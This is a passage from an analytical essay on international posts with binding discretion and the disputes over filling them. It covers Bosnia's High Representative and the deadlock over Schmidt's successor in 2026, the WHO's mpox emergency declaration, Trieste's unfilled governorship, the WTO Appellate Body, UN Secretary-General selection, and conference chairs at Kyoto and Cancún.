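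The case that the office lacks accountability is stronger. Bosnian voters cannot remove the High Representative, who answers to the council. An official in the office admitted in 1998 that "we don't know what we can't do." In 2006 Bosnia's Constitutional Court found that two men whom Ashdown had removed from public life had no effective means of appeal. In 2007 the next High Representative, Christian Schwarz-Schilling, issued an order barring proceedings that challenged his office's decisions. BiH Dayton Project is right that High Representatives punished people without a trial and then overrode the court, though it has an interest in making the powers look bad.

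A right of appeal would have slowed those dismissals and perhaps made them less effective against people who were obstructing the peace, but the High Representative could still have chosen a flag. The same person need not hold both the power to break a deadlock over legislation and the power to ban individuals from office.

### Appointing a High Representative over Russia's objection

Annex 10 calls for a High Representative "appointed consistent with" Security Council resolutions but sets out no procedure. In practice the PIC's Steering Board chooses, and the Bosnian parties have no formal vote. The board's members include the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Canada and the European Union, with Turkey representing the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. The Security Council then usually supports the choice, as it did unanimously for Inzko in 2009.

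In 2021 Russia, also a member of the board, opposed Schmidt. According to European Western Balkans' *Who will succeed Christian Schmidt as the High Representative in BiH?*, it held that the Security Council had to approve the appointment, and it also disliked the office's sweeping powers. The rest of the board appointed Schmidt anyway in May. In July Russia and China proposed that the Security Council close the office within twelve months, but the Council's other thirteen members abstained. Russia refused to recognise Schmidt, stopped taking part in the board's work and suspended its contribution to the office's budget.

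The board could ignore Russia's veto because the office did not need Russian money or troops, but doing so later caused trouble inside Bosnia. Dodik, whose promises had once persuaded Owen to postpone the Brčko decision, had become the leading Bosnian Serb nationalist. He argued that because the Security Council had never endorsed Schmidt, Schmidt was not a lawful High Representative and his decisions were void.

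In 2023 Schmidt annulled two Republika Srpska laws, one of which would have stopped the entity's official gazette from publishing his decisions. He also made defying the High Representative a crime. Dodik, by then the entity's president, signed the laws anyway. On 26 February 2025 the state court sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from political office for six years, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast*. An appeal panel upheld the sentence that August, according to the organisation's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast*.

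The conviction shows that Schmidt could enforce a decision against a powerful opponent, though it took two years. Dodik lost the presidency but still leads the entity's ruling party. Petritsch had created the court that convicted him by decree, and Schmidt had created the offence in the same way, so the conviction gave people who thought the Bonn powers unlawful no reason to change their minds.

### The split over Schmidt's successor

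Schmidt announced his resignation on 11 May 2026, citing personal reasons. European Western Balkans noted media reports that Washington had wanted him to leave, partly because he had expressed concern about an American-backed gas pipeline, the Southern Interconnection. The pipeline would link Bosnia to Croatia's gas network and reduce Bosnia's dependence on Russian gas.

The next day the American deputy ambassador to the UN, Tammy Bruce, told the Security Council that a successful outcome would be a next High Representative "with a far more limited set of responsibilities". She added that the United States might propose its own candidate, as The Straits Times' *US says next Bosnia peace envoy will have more limited role* reports. The dispute was therefore about the powers of the office, as well as who would hold it, from the start.

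The Steering Board met in Sarajevo on 3 and 4 June. The United States, Italy and Washington's usual non-European partners backed Antonio Zanardi Landi, a retired Italian ambassador. Germany, France, Britain and the EU wanted René Troccaz, who had recently been France's ambassador in Sarajevo. *Europe and US clash over name* (Spahic, 2026) reports that Zanardi Landi attended the meeting, which was unusual for a candidate.

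The board normally decides by consensus, so either side could block the other. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Politički razdor između SAD i EU* quotes the American embassy's warning that European indecision was forcing the United States to reconsider its role in Bosnia. The board tried again on 30 June. Most of its European members reportedly opposed Zanardi Landi, and Washington would not support Troccaz, according to *V BiH imenovali začasnega visokega predstavnika* (2026). The ambassadors set themselves a deadline of 14 July and put Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, in charge until then.

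They missed the deadline. Federalna's *Ambasadori UO PIC-a* (2026) reports that on 14 July the ambassadors recorded "without objection" that Crishock would carry on until they agreed on someone. Other names had circulated, including the Italian diplomat Maurizio Massari and Peter Sørensen, a Dane who had worked in the High Representative's office in the 1990s. In late October the post still had no permanent holder, and Russia maintained that the Dayton agreement did not provide for an acting one, according to Federalna's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a danas o BiH* (2026).

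The Steering Board's next regular meeting ended on 2 December, again without an appointment (Sarajevo Times, *Crishock after the PIC Session*, 2026). Crishock said that consultations were continuing and that he would stay until there was a consensus (N1, *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*).

The Americans and Europeans had already argued about this post at Dayton, when the job was only to coordinate, and the United States opposed at least three of the first seven High Representatives. The Europeans got their choice each time, largely because they paid most of the costs, and an American usually became the deputy. Jahja Muhasilović, a political scientist in Sarajevo, points out in an interview in Biogradlija Aksan (2026), *Muhasilović*, that the two sides had never fought over the appointment in public until 2026.

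The High Representative exists to settle a dispute among Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats over how strong the Bosnian state should be. This disagreement was instead between Washington and the European governments, which were competing over influence and reportedly over the pipeline. Spahic writes that the Americans expected the new High Representative to resolve the state property question so that construction could begin. Giving an outsider the power to decide had therefore added a dispute between the appointing governments to the one between the Bosnian parties.

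### Bargaining over the powers as well as the person

The board attached conditions to Crishock's appointment. In its statement of 30 June, reproduced in European Western Balkans' *Louis J. Crishock appointed as the Acting High Representative for BiH* (2026), it told him to preserve his predecessors' decisions and work under the council's political guidance. If anyone challenged those decisions, he was to take all necessary measures, "backed by the explicit political authority and guidance" of the board.

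Adi Ćerimagić, an analyst at the European Stability Initiative, a think tank, took this to mean that Crishock could use the executive powers only if someone threatened existing decisions or the Dayton agreement itself, and only with the governments' explicit support (European Western Balkans, 2026). Crishock described his authority more broadly, saying in July that he had the "full powers" of a High Representative, including the Bonn powers if the agreement or the country's peace and stability were seriously threatened (Federalna, *BiH između Washingtona i Bruxellesa*, 2026).

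Both descriptions limit the powers to emergencies, but they differ on who decides that an emergency exists. If Crishock needs the board's explicit backing each time, any member might be able to stop him, and the discretion that made the office useful has largely returned to the governments.

Narrowing a post's powers can make an appointment possible. Suppose the European governments put the harm to them from an American-backed High Representative with full powers at 10, compared with someone they chose, and the harm from an empty post at 6. They will block the appointment. If halving the powers also halves the harm to 5, they will accept the same person. This may be why they let an American take over when they would not accept an Italian whom the Americans supported. The American's term was also supposed to last only two weeks.

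The temporary arrangement then seems to have made delay easier, since having an acting official reduces the pressure to agree on a permanent one. The United States had an American running the office, and the Europeans had limited what he could do without them. ABC Color's *Se extiende el mandato interino del estadounidense Crishock como representante para Bosnia* (2026) reports that the EU's delegation in Bosnia warned against letting the acting role become permanent. Still, neither side had enough reason to give way. Ćerimagić thought the dispute had no real effect on events inside Bosnia, where parties were preparing for the October elections.

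Bruce wanted a more limited office, while Muhasilović and Spahic describe an American government that needed the High Representative to clear the way for a pipeline. Both could be true if Washington wanted the powers used for the pipeline and then abolished. European governments had reason to worry about both that use of the powers and their abolition.

Besides seeking a limit on future decrees, Republika Srpska's government urged the Security Council in October to support annulling the laws that High Representatives had already imposed, as Mondo's *SB UN o BiH* reports. The board's instruction to Crishock to protect past decisions was meant to counter this demand. Whoever takes the post will inherit almost three decades of decrees, so the appointment also affects whether old disputes stay settled.

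### The WHO Director-General and the mpox emergency

The Director-General's power comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every state. It is limited to deciding whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

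Governments must notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event might qualify as a public health emergency of international concern. The Director-General consults the affected state and asks a committee of outside experts for advice. Article 12 of the International Health Regulations also requires the Director-General to consider the scientific evidence, the risk of international spread and the likely interference with travel and trade. The Director-General then decides whether to declare an emergency, and neither the committee nor the affected state can veto the decision.

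In June 2022 the committee advised against declaring an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox that was spreading in countries where it had been rare. When the committee met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Two days later the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency anyway. By then countries had reported more than 16,000 cases and five deaths. It was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency without the committee's recommendation.

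At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, Tedros had waited for the committee to agree. Its members were divided over the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020, and he declared an emergency on 30 January, after they had come to support it. A rule requiring him to follow the committee's majority would have given the same result in January 2020 but not in July 2022, when he overrode a small majority.

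A declaration obliges states to do very little. It allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, for instance on vaccination, surveillance or travel, but the regulations define these as non-binding advice that lapses after three months unless renewed. A government that goes further and turns away travellers or goods must give the WHO its reasons but does not need permission. When Tedros declared the Covid-19 emergency, he advised against restricting travel, but dozens of governments did so anyway.

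The declaration can still have large effects, because donors release money and health ministries take notice. But the Director-General has binding discretion only over whether the WHO calls something an emergency, and each government decides how to respond. Amendments in force since September 2025 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General also declares. In the WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025, governments wrote that nothing in it lets the Director-General order changes to national law.

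### Why the WHO post is easier to fill

The WHO's Executive Board nominates candidates for Director-General, and the member states elect one by secret ballot for a five-year term, renewable once. No state has a veto, unlike in the selection of a UN Secretary-General. In 2017 Tedros beat the British candidate, David Nabarro, by 133 votes to 50 in the final round. The vote took a single day, although the campaign had been unpleasant. An adviser to Nabarro had accused Tedros of covering up cholera outbreaks when he was Ethiopia's health minister.

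Ethiopia, Tedros's own country, was the fiercest opponent of his re-election in 2022. Its government was fighting a war in Tigray, accused him of supporting its enemies there and asked the WHO to investigate him. Germany and other states nominated him in Ethiopia's place, and he won 155 of 160 votes as the only candidate. Under the Steering Board's consensus rule, an objection like Ethiopia's could have left the post empty.

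Governments have reason to fight harder over the choice of High Representative, who can change a country's laws and end a politician's career, than over the choice of Director-General, who can declare an emergency that governments may ignore. But the voting rules for the two posts also differ, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the powers from the effect of the veto. The quarrels over the High Representative at Dayton, before the Bonn powers existed, suggest that prestige and influence are enough to start a fight. The veto better explains why the 2026 fight had no end date.

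A weakness of majority voting is that a dissatisfied government can leave. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO, complaining about its handling of Covid-19, its failure to reform and the size of American contributions. The organisation lost its largest government donor, but its Director-General could still declare an emergency.

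## Posts left empty because governments could not agree on a person

Bosnia has an acting High Representative while governments argue over a permanent one, but other posts with wide powers to decide have been left empty. The Free Territory of Trieste, which formally existed from 1947 to 1954, never had the governor its founding treaty called for, and the appeals court of the World Trade Organization (WTO) lost its last judge in 2020. The contest to become the next UN Secretary-General was also deadlocked in early December 2026. A Secretary-General can decide very little alone, so that case helps test how far a post's powers explain deadlock over who fills it.

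### Trieste's missing governor

After the Second World War, Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed Trieste, a port at the head of the Adriatic. British and American troops held the city, and Yugoslav troops held the area to its south. The 1947 peace treaty with Italy made both areas a Free Territory under the UN Security Council's protection, with an elected assembly and a governor.

The governor would serve for five years and could not be a citizen of Italy, Yugoslavia or the territory. A governor who thought a law violated the territory's statute could send it back to the assembly. In an emergency that threatened independence, public order or human rights, the governor could order any suitable measure and take control of the police, but had to report this to the Security Council at once. Westendorp later claimed similar emergency powers in Bosnia, but the governor's were explicitly written into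 the treaty.

The Council had to choose the governor after consulting Italy and Yugoslavia, and each of its five permanent members had a veto. In December 1946 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union promised to do their utmost to have a governor ready when the treaty came into force. When it did, on 15 September 1947, the Council had still not chosen one.

Britain blamed Moscow for the vacancy. In the UN Security Council's *Four Hundred and Eleventh Meeting* (1949), the British delegate said that the Western powers had given the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, five names in February 1947 and waited two months for a reply. By late April the American delegate could accept any of six candidates and the British delegate any of five, while Gromyko would accept only the two whom Moscow had proposed. The others rejected both, and in June they rejected a third Soviet candidate.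 Moscow took more than eight months to accept a nominee it had not proposed, and it then picked one on whom the other governments disagreed.

The Council next asked Italy and Yugoslavia to find a governor themselves. *Letter from the Representative of Yugoslavia Addressed to the Secretary-General* (Vilfan, 1948) gives the Yugoslav side. Yugoslavia proposed a Norwegian judge, a Czechoslovak general and a Swedish senator. Italy wanted somebody from a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, because it could hardly accept a citizen of a country it had fought. Yugoslavia pointed out that Sweden had been neutral and that Italy had never fought Norway. Italy then named two Swiss candidates who had both already turned the job down. After another exchange, the two governments had considered nine candidates in eleven days and agreed on none.

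So far this fits Riker's argument, since each side rejected anyone who might favour the other. But by then Washington no longer wanted a governor. *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative*, a secret US State Department telegram from about January 1948, described the department as "content to maintain the status quo" until an outstanding candidate appeared. The department thought the 10,000 American and British troops in Trieste too useful to put at risk. If Moscow accepted a Western candidate, such as the South African diplomat Leif Egeland, one of the people Italy had just proposed, the American delegate was to reply that after so many months somebody had to check whether the candidate was still available.

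In March 1948, a few weeks before an Italian election, the United States, Britain and France proposed giving the whole territory back to Italy. They argued that Yugoslavia had in effect absorbed its zone, which made a governor's job impossible. The Soviet Union called the proposal an election manoeuvre.

In February 1949, the Soviet delegate accepted Colonel Flückiger, whom Britain had nominated in 1947. Britain replied that it would no longer consider any appointment. When the Soviet Union forced a vote that May, Flückiger got two votes in favour, with none against and nine abstentions, according to the UN Security Council's *Four Hundred and Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1949). He needed seven votes, so the nomination failed without a veto.

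The governments had spent two years arguing about names, but agreeing on one did not fill the post. The treaty left the military commanders in charge of their zones until a governor took office. Foreign troops would then have had to leave within about four and a half months unless the governor asked them to stay. Any governor, however fair, would therefore have put the Western position in the city at risk. Although the early vetoes look like a dispute over who should decide, the governments that refused later preferred an empty post to any governor.

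The appointment was still on the Council's agenda in late 1953. American and British diplomats settled the dispute in 1954 by negotiating first with Yugoslavia and then with Italy. Under a memorandum signed in London on 5 October, Italy took over the city and its surroundings, and Yugoslavia kept its own zone and gained a few villages. The two countries formalised the border in 1975. The mediators had no power to impose this division, but it helped that it largely followed the line the armies already held.

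### How the Appellate Body lost its judges

The WTO's Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes between governments. It had seven judges, three of whom sat on each case, and they served four-year terms that could be renewed once. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade case could block the ruling. The WTO's founders abolished that veto, so a ruling takes effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But they left the appointment of judges to a consensus of all WTO members, so a government that disliked the rulings could still block appointments.

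In 2016 the United States refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the WTO's Appellate Body, and cited rulings he had taken part in. This fits the simple argument about vetoes, since a government rejected a decider because of his decisions. From 2017, however, the United States refused to let the WTO start choosing replacements, whoever the candidates were. Two of the last three members finished their terms on 10 December 2019, which left too few to hear a new appeal. The remaining member's term ended in November 2020.

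The United States complained that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, let members finish cases after their terms had expired, ruled on questions it did not need to answer and treated its own past rulings as precedent. These complaints stemmed from cases the United States had lost over its trade defences, especially a practice called zeroing. If a foreign company sold one item in America for $10 less than it charged at home and another for $10 more, it was not underselling on average. Under zeroing, American officials counted the second price difference as zero, found an average gap of $5 and could charge a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the practice, and the United States replied that it had never agreed to a rule forbidding it.

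In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, drafted a decision that restated the deadline and the limits on what the judges could review. The United States rejected it, arguing that the WTO first had to understand why the judges had ignored the existing rules. About 130 members backed a proposal to fill the seats, and by early 2025 the United States had blocked it more than 80 times, under presidents of both parties. The United States objected to how much the judges could decide, so a more acceptable candidate could not have ended the dispute.

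The vacancies also gave losing governments their old veto back. A government that loses the first stage of a case can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body with no members. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel ore exports, as did the United States in 2023 after losing cases about its steel and aluminium tariffs.

In 2020 the European Union, China and other members set up a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under a WTO rule that lets governments agree to arbitrate. They chose a pool of ten arbitrators within months, also by consensus, and three of the ten hear each appeal. The arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, in a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe. By mid-2025 the arrangement covered more than fifty WTO members, including Japan and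 Britain. It works for governments that still want binding rulings, but it does not bind India, Indonesia or the United States, whose objections caused the deadlock, because they have not joined.

### The 1981 deadlock over the Secretary-General

The UN General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation. A candidate needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France.

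In 1981 Kurt Waldheim wanted a third term as UN Secretary-General, and Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania had Africa's support. Arab News recounts that China kept vetoing Waldheim, the United States kept blocking Salim, and the Security Council voted 16 times without a result. In December Uganda's ambassador, Olara Otunnu, took over the Council's presidency. He persuaded both men to withdraw and held a straw poll, an informal secret ballot, to find a candidate no permanent member would veto. Within days the Council chose Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru.

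Straw polls make it easier for governments to reveal whom they could accept. A government can take back a secret vote more easily than a formal veto, which commits it in front of the candidate and the candidate's supporters. Otunnu had no power to choose anybody, but he ended the deadlock by changing the procedure and removing the two candidates on whom the great powers had fixed their positions. This supports the claim that a mediator can succeed without binding discretion. However, the method could work only if there was a candidate all five powers would accept.

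### Ten polls in 2026

António Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026. The Council has again used straw polls to choose his successor, and Otunnu is now one of the candidates. The National's *UAE's Nusseibeh makes gains in race to become next UN leader* (2026) reports that in the tenth poll, on 30 November, every candidate faced opposition from at least one permanent member, and all five permanent members opposed Otunnu. Only the 1996 selection had needed as many polls.

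Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development agency, would have had enough votes for a recommendation without the veto. Her support fell from ten votes in July to seven in August, then rose to nine in September, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). It reached 12 in early November and was 11 in the tenth poll, with two permanent members against her. UA.News' *The UN Security Council Has Not Agreed on a Successor to Guterres* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, presumes that these are the United States and Russia.

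Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, who joined the race in October, had only eight votes, but the number of permanent members opposing her fell from three to one between the last two polls. A diplomat told The National that the remaining opponent was probably Britain. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had seven votes, and three permanent members opposed him.

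Council members have also argued about the ballot papers. Giving the permanent members red ballots shows whether a candidate faces a possible veto, which unmarked ballots would hide. Arab News reports that by mid-November, Russia, the United States and Bahrain wanted the red ballots and most other members did not. The Council used them in both of its later polls. This dispute over procedure delayed the voting only briefly.

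After the tenth poll, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, raised the possibility of a caretaker. Guterres cannot stay on, because the General Assembly's resolution on his second term requires him and his deputy to leave at the end of the year. Appointing a caretaker would normally also require a recommendation from the Council, so a candidate could face the same vetoes.

The General Assembly has bypassed the Council before. In 1950 it extended the term of Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, by three years after the Soviet Union vetoed his reappointment. In 1961, after Dag Hammarskjöld died in office, it appointed U Thant of Burma as acting Secretary-General under a compromise.

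The Council had still not agreed on a successor by 4 December, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. Five of its ten elected seats change hands on 1 January, but the members with vetoes stay the same. The selection is late but has not yet failed. The Council has decided later in December before, recommending Kofi Annan on 13 December 1996 and Waldheim, for his first term, on 21 December 1971.

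### Fighting over an office with little power to decide

The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff, appoints senior officials and can bring threats to peace before the Security Council, but cannot order a government to do anything. Annan could complete the Cyprus plan in 2004 only because the parties had asked him to. If governments fought over appointments mainly because the appointee would make binding decisions for them, they should have found it easy to agree on a Secretary-General.

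Washington and Moscow are competing for influence. Washington wants a secretary-general who will contain spending and concentrate on peace and security, and Moscow reportedly wants one less critical of its war in Ukraine, according to Arab News. A group of Republican members of Congress has urged the United States to veto Grynspan over her alleged views on abortion. A veto may also be useful in bargaining over other issues. In 1996, France repeatedly objected to Annan until he made a deal with Paris.

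The 2026 race, like the quarrels over the High Representative at Dayton, shows that governments can deadlock over whom to appoint even when that person will have little power to make binding decisions.

### Powerful posts that governments do fill

Trieste and the Appellate Body are well known because governments failed to fill their posts. Appointments made on time get little attention, so a list of well-known vacancies makes deadlock look more common than it is. The table therefore also includes some posts that governments have filled.

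| Post | Power to make binding decisions | Could one government block an appointment? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor of Trieste, 1947–54 | Wide | Yes, a permanent member | Never filled |
| Appellate Body, 1995–2016 | Wide in trade disputes | Yes | Filled, with some delays |
| Appellate Body, from 2017 | The same | Yes | No new members |
| UN Secretary-General, 2006 and 2016 | Little | Yes, a permanent member | Chosen in October |
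| UN Secretary-General, 2026 | Little | Yes, a permanent member | No choice by 4 December |
| WTO Director-General, 2020–21 | Little | Yes, in practice | Empty for six months |
| Court of Justice of the European Union | Wide | Yes | Filled regularly |
| International Court of Justice | Binding in the cases it hears | No | Filled regularly |

Governments fill some very powerful posts, so the amount of power does not explain why others stay empty. The EU's Court of Justice can overrule national law and fine governments, and all 27 governments must agree on every judge. They do agree, largely because each country has one judge on the court. A government that rejected another's nominee would risk having its own rejected, and a single judge among 27 can rarely settle a case alone. When governments choose a sole arbitrator or a High Representative, there is only one post to fill, so they cannot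 accept each other's nominees in the same way.

The WTO's Director-General, by contrast, mostly administers and mediates. In October 2020 nearly every member was ready to appoint Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala of Nigeria, but the United States blocked her, preferring a South Korean candidate. The members had already failed to agree on which of the four deputies should be caretaker, so all four carried on together. The deadlock ended in February 2021, soon after Joe Biden became president, with no change to the job or the rules.

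Vetoes come closer to explaining the pattern. They make a long vacancy possible, though a government still needs a reason to use one. Judges of the International Court of Justice need a majority in both the General Assembly and the Security Council, and the permanent members have no veto in these elections. In 2017 the two bodies backed different candidates for the last seat through several rounds of voting, until Britain withdrew its judge and lost the place it had held on the court since 1946. With a veto, Britain could have held out much longer. But governments also filled the Appellate Body for two decades under the consensus rule, and the Security Council chose Secretaries-General with time to spare in 2006 and 2016, when its permanent members had the same veto they have now.

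Rivalry partly explains why these posts stay empty. Arab News describes the permanent members as more divided than at any time in decades, and the Cold War was beginning as the Council looked for a governor of Trieste. But rivals sometimes agree on deciders, as Eritrea and Ethiopia did through their commissioners soon after a war. A government may also prefer an empty post to any candidate it could hope for, in which case its complaints about particular names will be misleading. The United States was close to this position over Trieste, where the vacancy kept its troops in the city, and over the Appellate Body, where the vacancy spared it adverse rulings.

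When a decider has the power to impose a painful result, whoever expects to lose has more reason to prefer an empty post. This is less true of the Secretary-General, because no permanent member gains much from a vacancy. Both Waltz and his Russian counterpart have said they want a decision before the end of the year. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group had been fairly confident that there would be a deal before Christmas, but he told the Associated Press in early December that a vacancy was becoming more credible every day.

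## Conference chairs who wrote the compromise or overruled an objection

Olara Otunnu ended the deadlock of 1981 by changing how the Security Council voted. Other chairs of international talks have gone further. Some wrote the terms delegations could not agree on, and one declared a decision adopted while a delegation was still objecting. None of them held binding discretion, but they gained something close to it through a chair's ordinary duties: writing the draft, hearing each side's limits in private, and declaring when the delegations have agreed.

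### How a chair can steer a decision that needs everyone's consent

Governments that hide what they would accept can miss a deal they would all prefer to deadlock. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, argues that they deal with this by telling the chair their real limits in private meetings and letting the chair write a single negotiating text that replaces all the rival proposals.

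The chair can use the same knowledge to choose among the possible deals. Suppose one group of states needs at least 40 out of 100, the other will concede up to 60, and only the chair knows both limits. A chair who favours the first group can propose 58, which the second group will still accept. If a third group refuses anything above 50, a chair who needs consensus has to come down to 50, while one who needs only a majority might ignore that group. Tallberg therefore expects chairs to have less influence over who gains when everyone must consent. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, who studied four UN cases, also count decision-making rules among the main constraints on a chair.

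The second group could still reject 58 and hold out for less. A single text makes that harder, because once delegations accept it as the basis for talks, they usually need general agreement to change it. A delegation that dislikes one clause must either persuade the clause's supporters to drop it or reject the whole draft. If the draft also contains thirty clauses the delegation wants, it could lose those by rejecting the draft.

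Finally, the chair asks whether anyone objects, hears nothing and brings down the gavel. A delegation that hesitates may lose its chance to object, and a chair may decide that an objection does not count. The UN's *The Chair's Activities in Guiding the Work of a Committee* notes that many experienced chairs use personal initiatives only as a last resort.

### The Law of the Sea conference takes back the pen

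The third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea met from 1973 to 1982 and began without an agreed draft. By 1975 its roughly 150 delegations had many rival proposals, so they asked the chairs of the three main committees to write a single text. The conference's president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, stressed that the text was informal and did not bind any delegation.

The chairs' draft gave coastal states a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles and an economic zone of 200, and let ships and aircraft pass through international straits. The final treaty kept these rules. Many delegations already leaned toward them before the chairs wrote the draft, but afterwards a state that wanted something different had to win support for an amendment.

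Deep-sea mining was harder to agree on. Industrial countries wanted guaranteed access for their companies, while developing countries wanted an international authority to control the minerals. In 1977 a group led by the Norwegian minister Jens Evensen worked out a compromise. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on mining, then changed it in the developing countries' favour before the next text came out. The American delegation objected to the new terms and to how Engo had produced them.

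Engo had lost the other side's trust by using his control of the draft too openly. The delegations responded in 1978 by barring chairs from revising the text on their own initiative unless the change had widespread and substantial support in the full conference.

The United States forced a vote on the finished convention in April 1982. The convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, but the United States voted against it and did not sign. Most other industrial countries also stayed out until governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994. The single text had helped negotiators settle the rules on navigation and coastal zones, but rich countries still did not accept mining rules that they thought were worse than having no rules.

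### Arthur Dunkel fills in the gaps

Governments opened the Uruguay Round of trade talks in 1986 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, and planned to finish in December 1990. The planned final meeting broke down because the European Community (EC), which later became part of the EU, would not cut its farm subsidies as far as the United States and other farm exporters demanded.

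Chairs were already drafting texts on smaller subjects. In June 1990, the chair of the intellectual property talks combined governments' rival drafts into one document, with their disagreements marked in square brackets. He then issued six revised versions on his own responsibility. Adrian Otten, then a secretariat official, recalls that the chair sometimes put a suggestion into the next draft to see whether delegations would accept it (in the same book as Taubman's *Thematic review*, 2015).

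Arthur Dunkel, GATT's director-general, issued a 441-page draft agreement for the entire Uruguay Round on 20 December 1991. Most of it recorded what delegations had negotiated, but he decided the terms himself in a few important areas. Raghavan (1992) reported in *The Optimists and Pessimists on the Uruguay Round* that Dunkel adjourned the meeting straight after his speech, and that delegations got the text at midnight and had to wait until January to respond.

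When the delegations met again, Dunkel said the draft's main weakness was that in some areas "arbitration and conciliation" by the chair had replaced negotiation. He nevertheless asked them not to list their detailed objections, and said they should change only what they could all agree to change without unravelling the package. Raghavan (1992), in *One More Final Sprint to Success or Failure*, thought this would in practice stop everyone except the major powers from seeking changes. Many developing countries had seen the proposals for the first time on 20 December.

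Australia accepted the package. EC ministers decided within three days that the farm proposals needed changes (Hansard, 1992). The American trade representative, Carla Hills, said Dunkel had failed to secure a consensus and nothing in the draft was agreed yet (Los Angeles Times, *U.S., Europe Fail Again to Achieve Farm Trade Deal*). Many diplomats from developing countries told Raghavan privately that the package offered them little, but they might lose more if talks continued.

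The United States and the EC settled most of their farm dispute between themselves in November 1992. Dunkel had proposed that governments cut the volume of subsidised farm exports by 24 per cent. The two powers lowered this to 21 per cent and exempted some of the EC's payments to farmers from cuts. Governments changed other parts of the draft much less. An Indian negotiator recalls, in an account published by the South Centre (2025), that the intellectual property text went through crucial changes by the end of 1991 but only minor ones in 1993. On 15 December 1993, 117 countries reached consensus on the final agreement, according to *The Uruguay Round of Trade Negotiations*. The agreement created the WTO, which Dunkel's draft had included under another name.

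Dunkel had left office some months earlier. His draft resolved many questions and gave the two largest traders a figure to bargain from, but they themselves settled the dispute that had stopped the round.

### Raúl Estrada's last night at Kyoto

In December 1997 governments met in Kyoto to agree on limits to industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Raúl Estrada, an Argentine diplomat who had led the preparatory talks since 1995, chaired the main negotiating committee. The committee began its last session at one in the morning on 11 December, after the deadline, and went through the draft article by article, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on environmental talks. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the interpreters had gone home by the time Estrada brought down his gavel.

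Two articles could have wrecked the agreement. The United States wanted emissions trading, under which a country that cut its emissions by more than it had promised could sell the surplus. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Kyoto conference yields treaty U.S. Congress likely to reject* reports that the United States had held up an apparent deal the previous night, partly because trading was missing. China, India and other developing countries objected to trading. Estrada suspended the meeting, returned with a short clause that allowed trading but left its rules for later, and quickly declared it adopted.

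The other article would have let developing countries voluntarily take on binding emission limits. The United States also wanted this one, but several developing countries objected, and this time Estrada dropped the article for lack of consensus. In a confidential cable published by the National Security Archive, American officials regretted the loss but still praised his "skillful leadership".

Estrada had faced objections to both articles. In effect, he granted the United States one of its demands and sided with its opponents on the other, a trade the delegations had not managed to make themselves. Exhaustion probably helped, since a delegation that reopened one article at dawn risked losing the treaty.

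But he could not bind the US Senate, which had voted 95 to 0 that July against any climate treaty that set limits for industrial countries and none for developing ones. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. It came into force in 2005 without the United States, then the world's largest emitter.

### Patricia Espinosa and Bolivia's objection

In 2009 a handful of governments blocked the adoption of an accord that a group of leaders had negotiated at a climate conference in Copenhagen, so the conference only took note of it. Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, chaired the next conference, in Cancún in December 2010. By the last night only Bolivia still opposed the proposed decisions. Its ambassador, Pablo Solón, said they would allow the world to warm by 4°C.

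Espinosa noted Bolivia's objections and declared the decisions adopted. Solón protested that the country overruled might be "Bolivia tonight, but it could be any country tomorrow", according to an account in Ecolomics International's *Cancun 2010 Analyses*. Espinosa replied that she could not let one country veto what 193 others wanted. "The rule of consensus does not mean unanimity," she said, as quoted in Climate Action's *Cancun agreement is ecocide says UN ambassador*.

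The governments had never agreed on voting rules for their climate conferences, so they made decisions by consensus, which they had not defined. The American delegate said their practice had been closer to "general agreement", according to the Canadian politician Elizabeth May's live notes, *CMP meeting suspended and on to COP*. But Bolivia's reading was more common. The Law of the Sea convention defines consensus as the absence of any formal objection, and the WTO's founding agreement uses nearly the same test.

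Espinosa's ruling held because nearly everyone else wanted the decisions. Under the draft rules that the conference applied provisionally, Bolivia could have appealed the ruling, but would have needed a majority to overturn it. So Espinosa had used the chair's authority to apply something close to majority rule, which the governments had never agreed to adopt.

The decisions stood and led to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in poorer countries. They required little of Bolivia, because each government's emission pledge was voluntary. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that most participants were satisfied but thought the result was a relatively small step.

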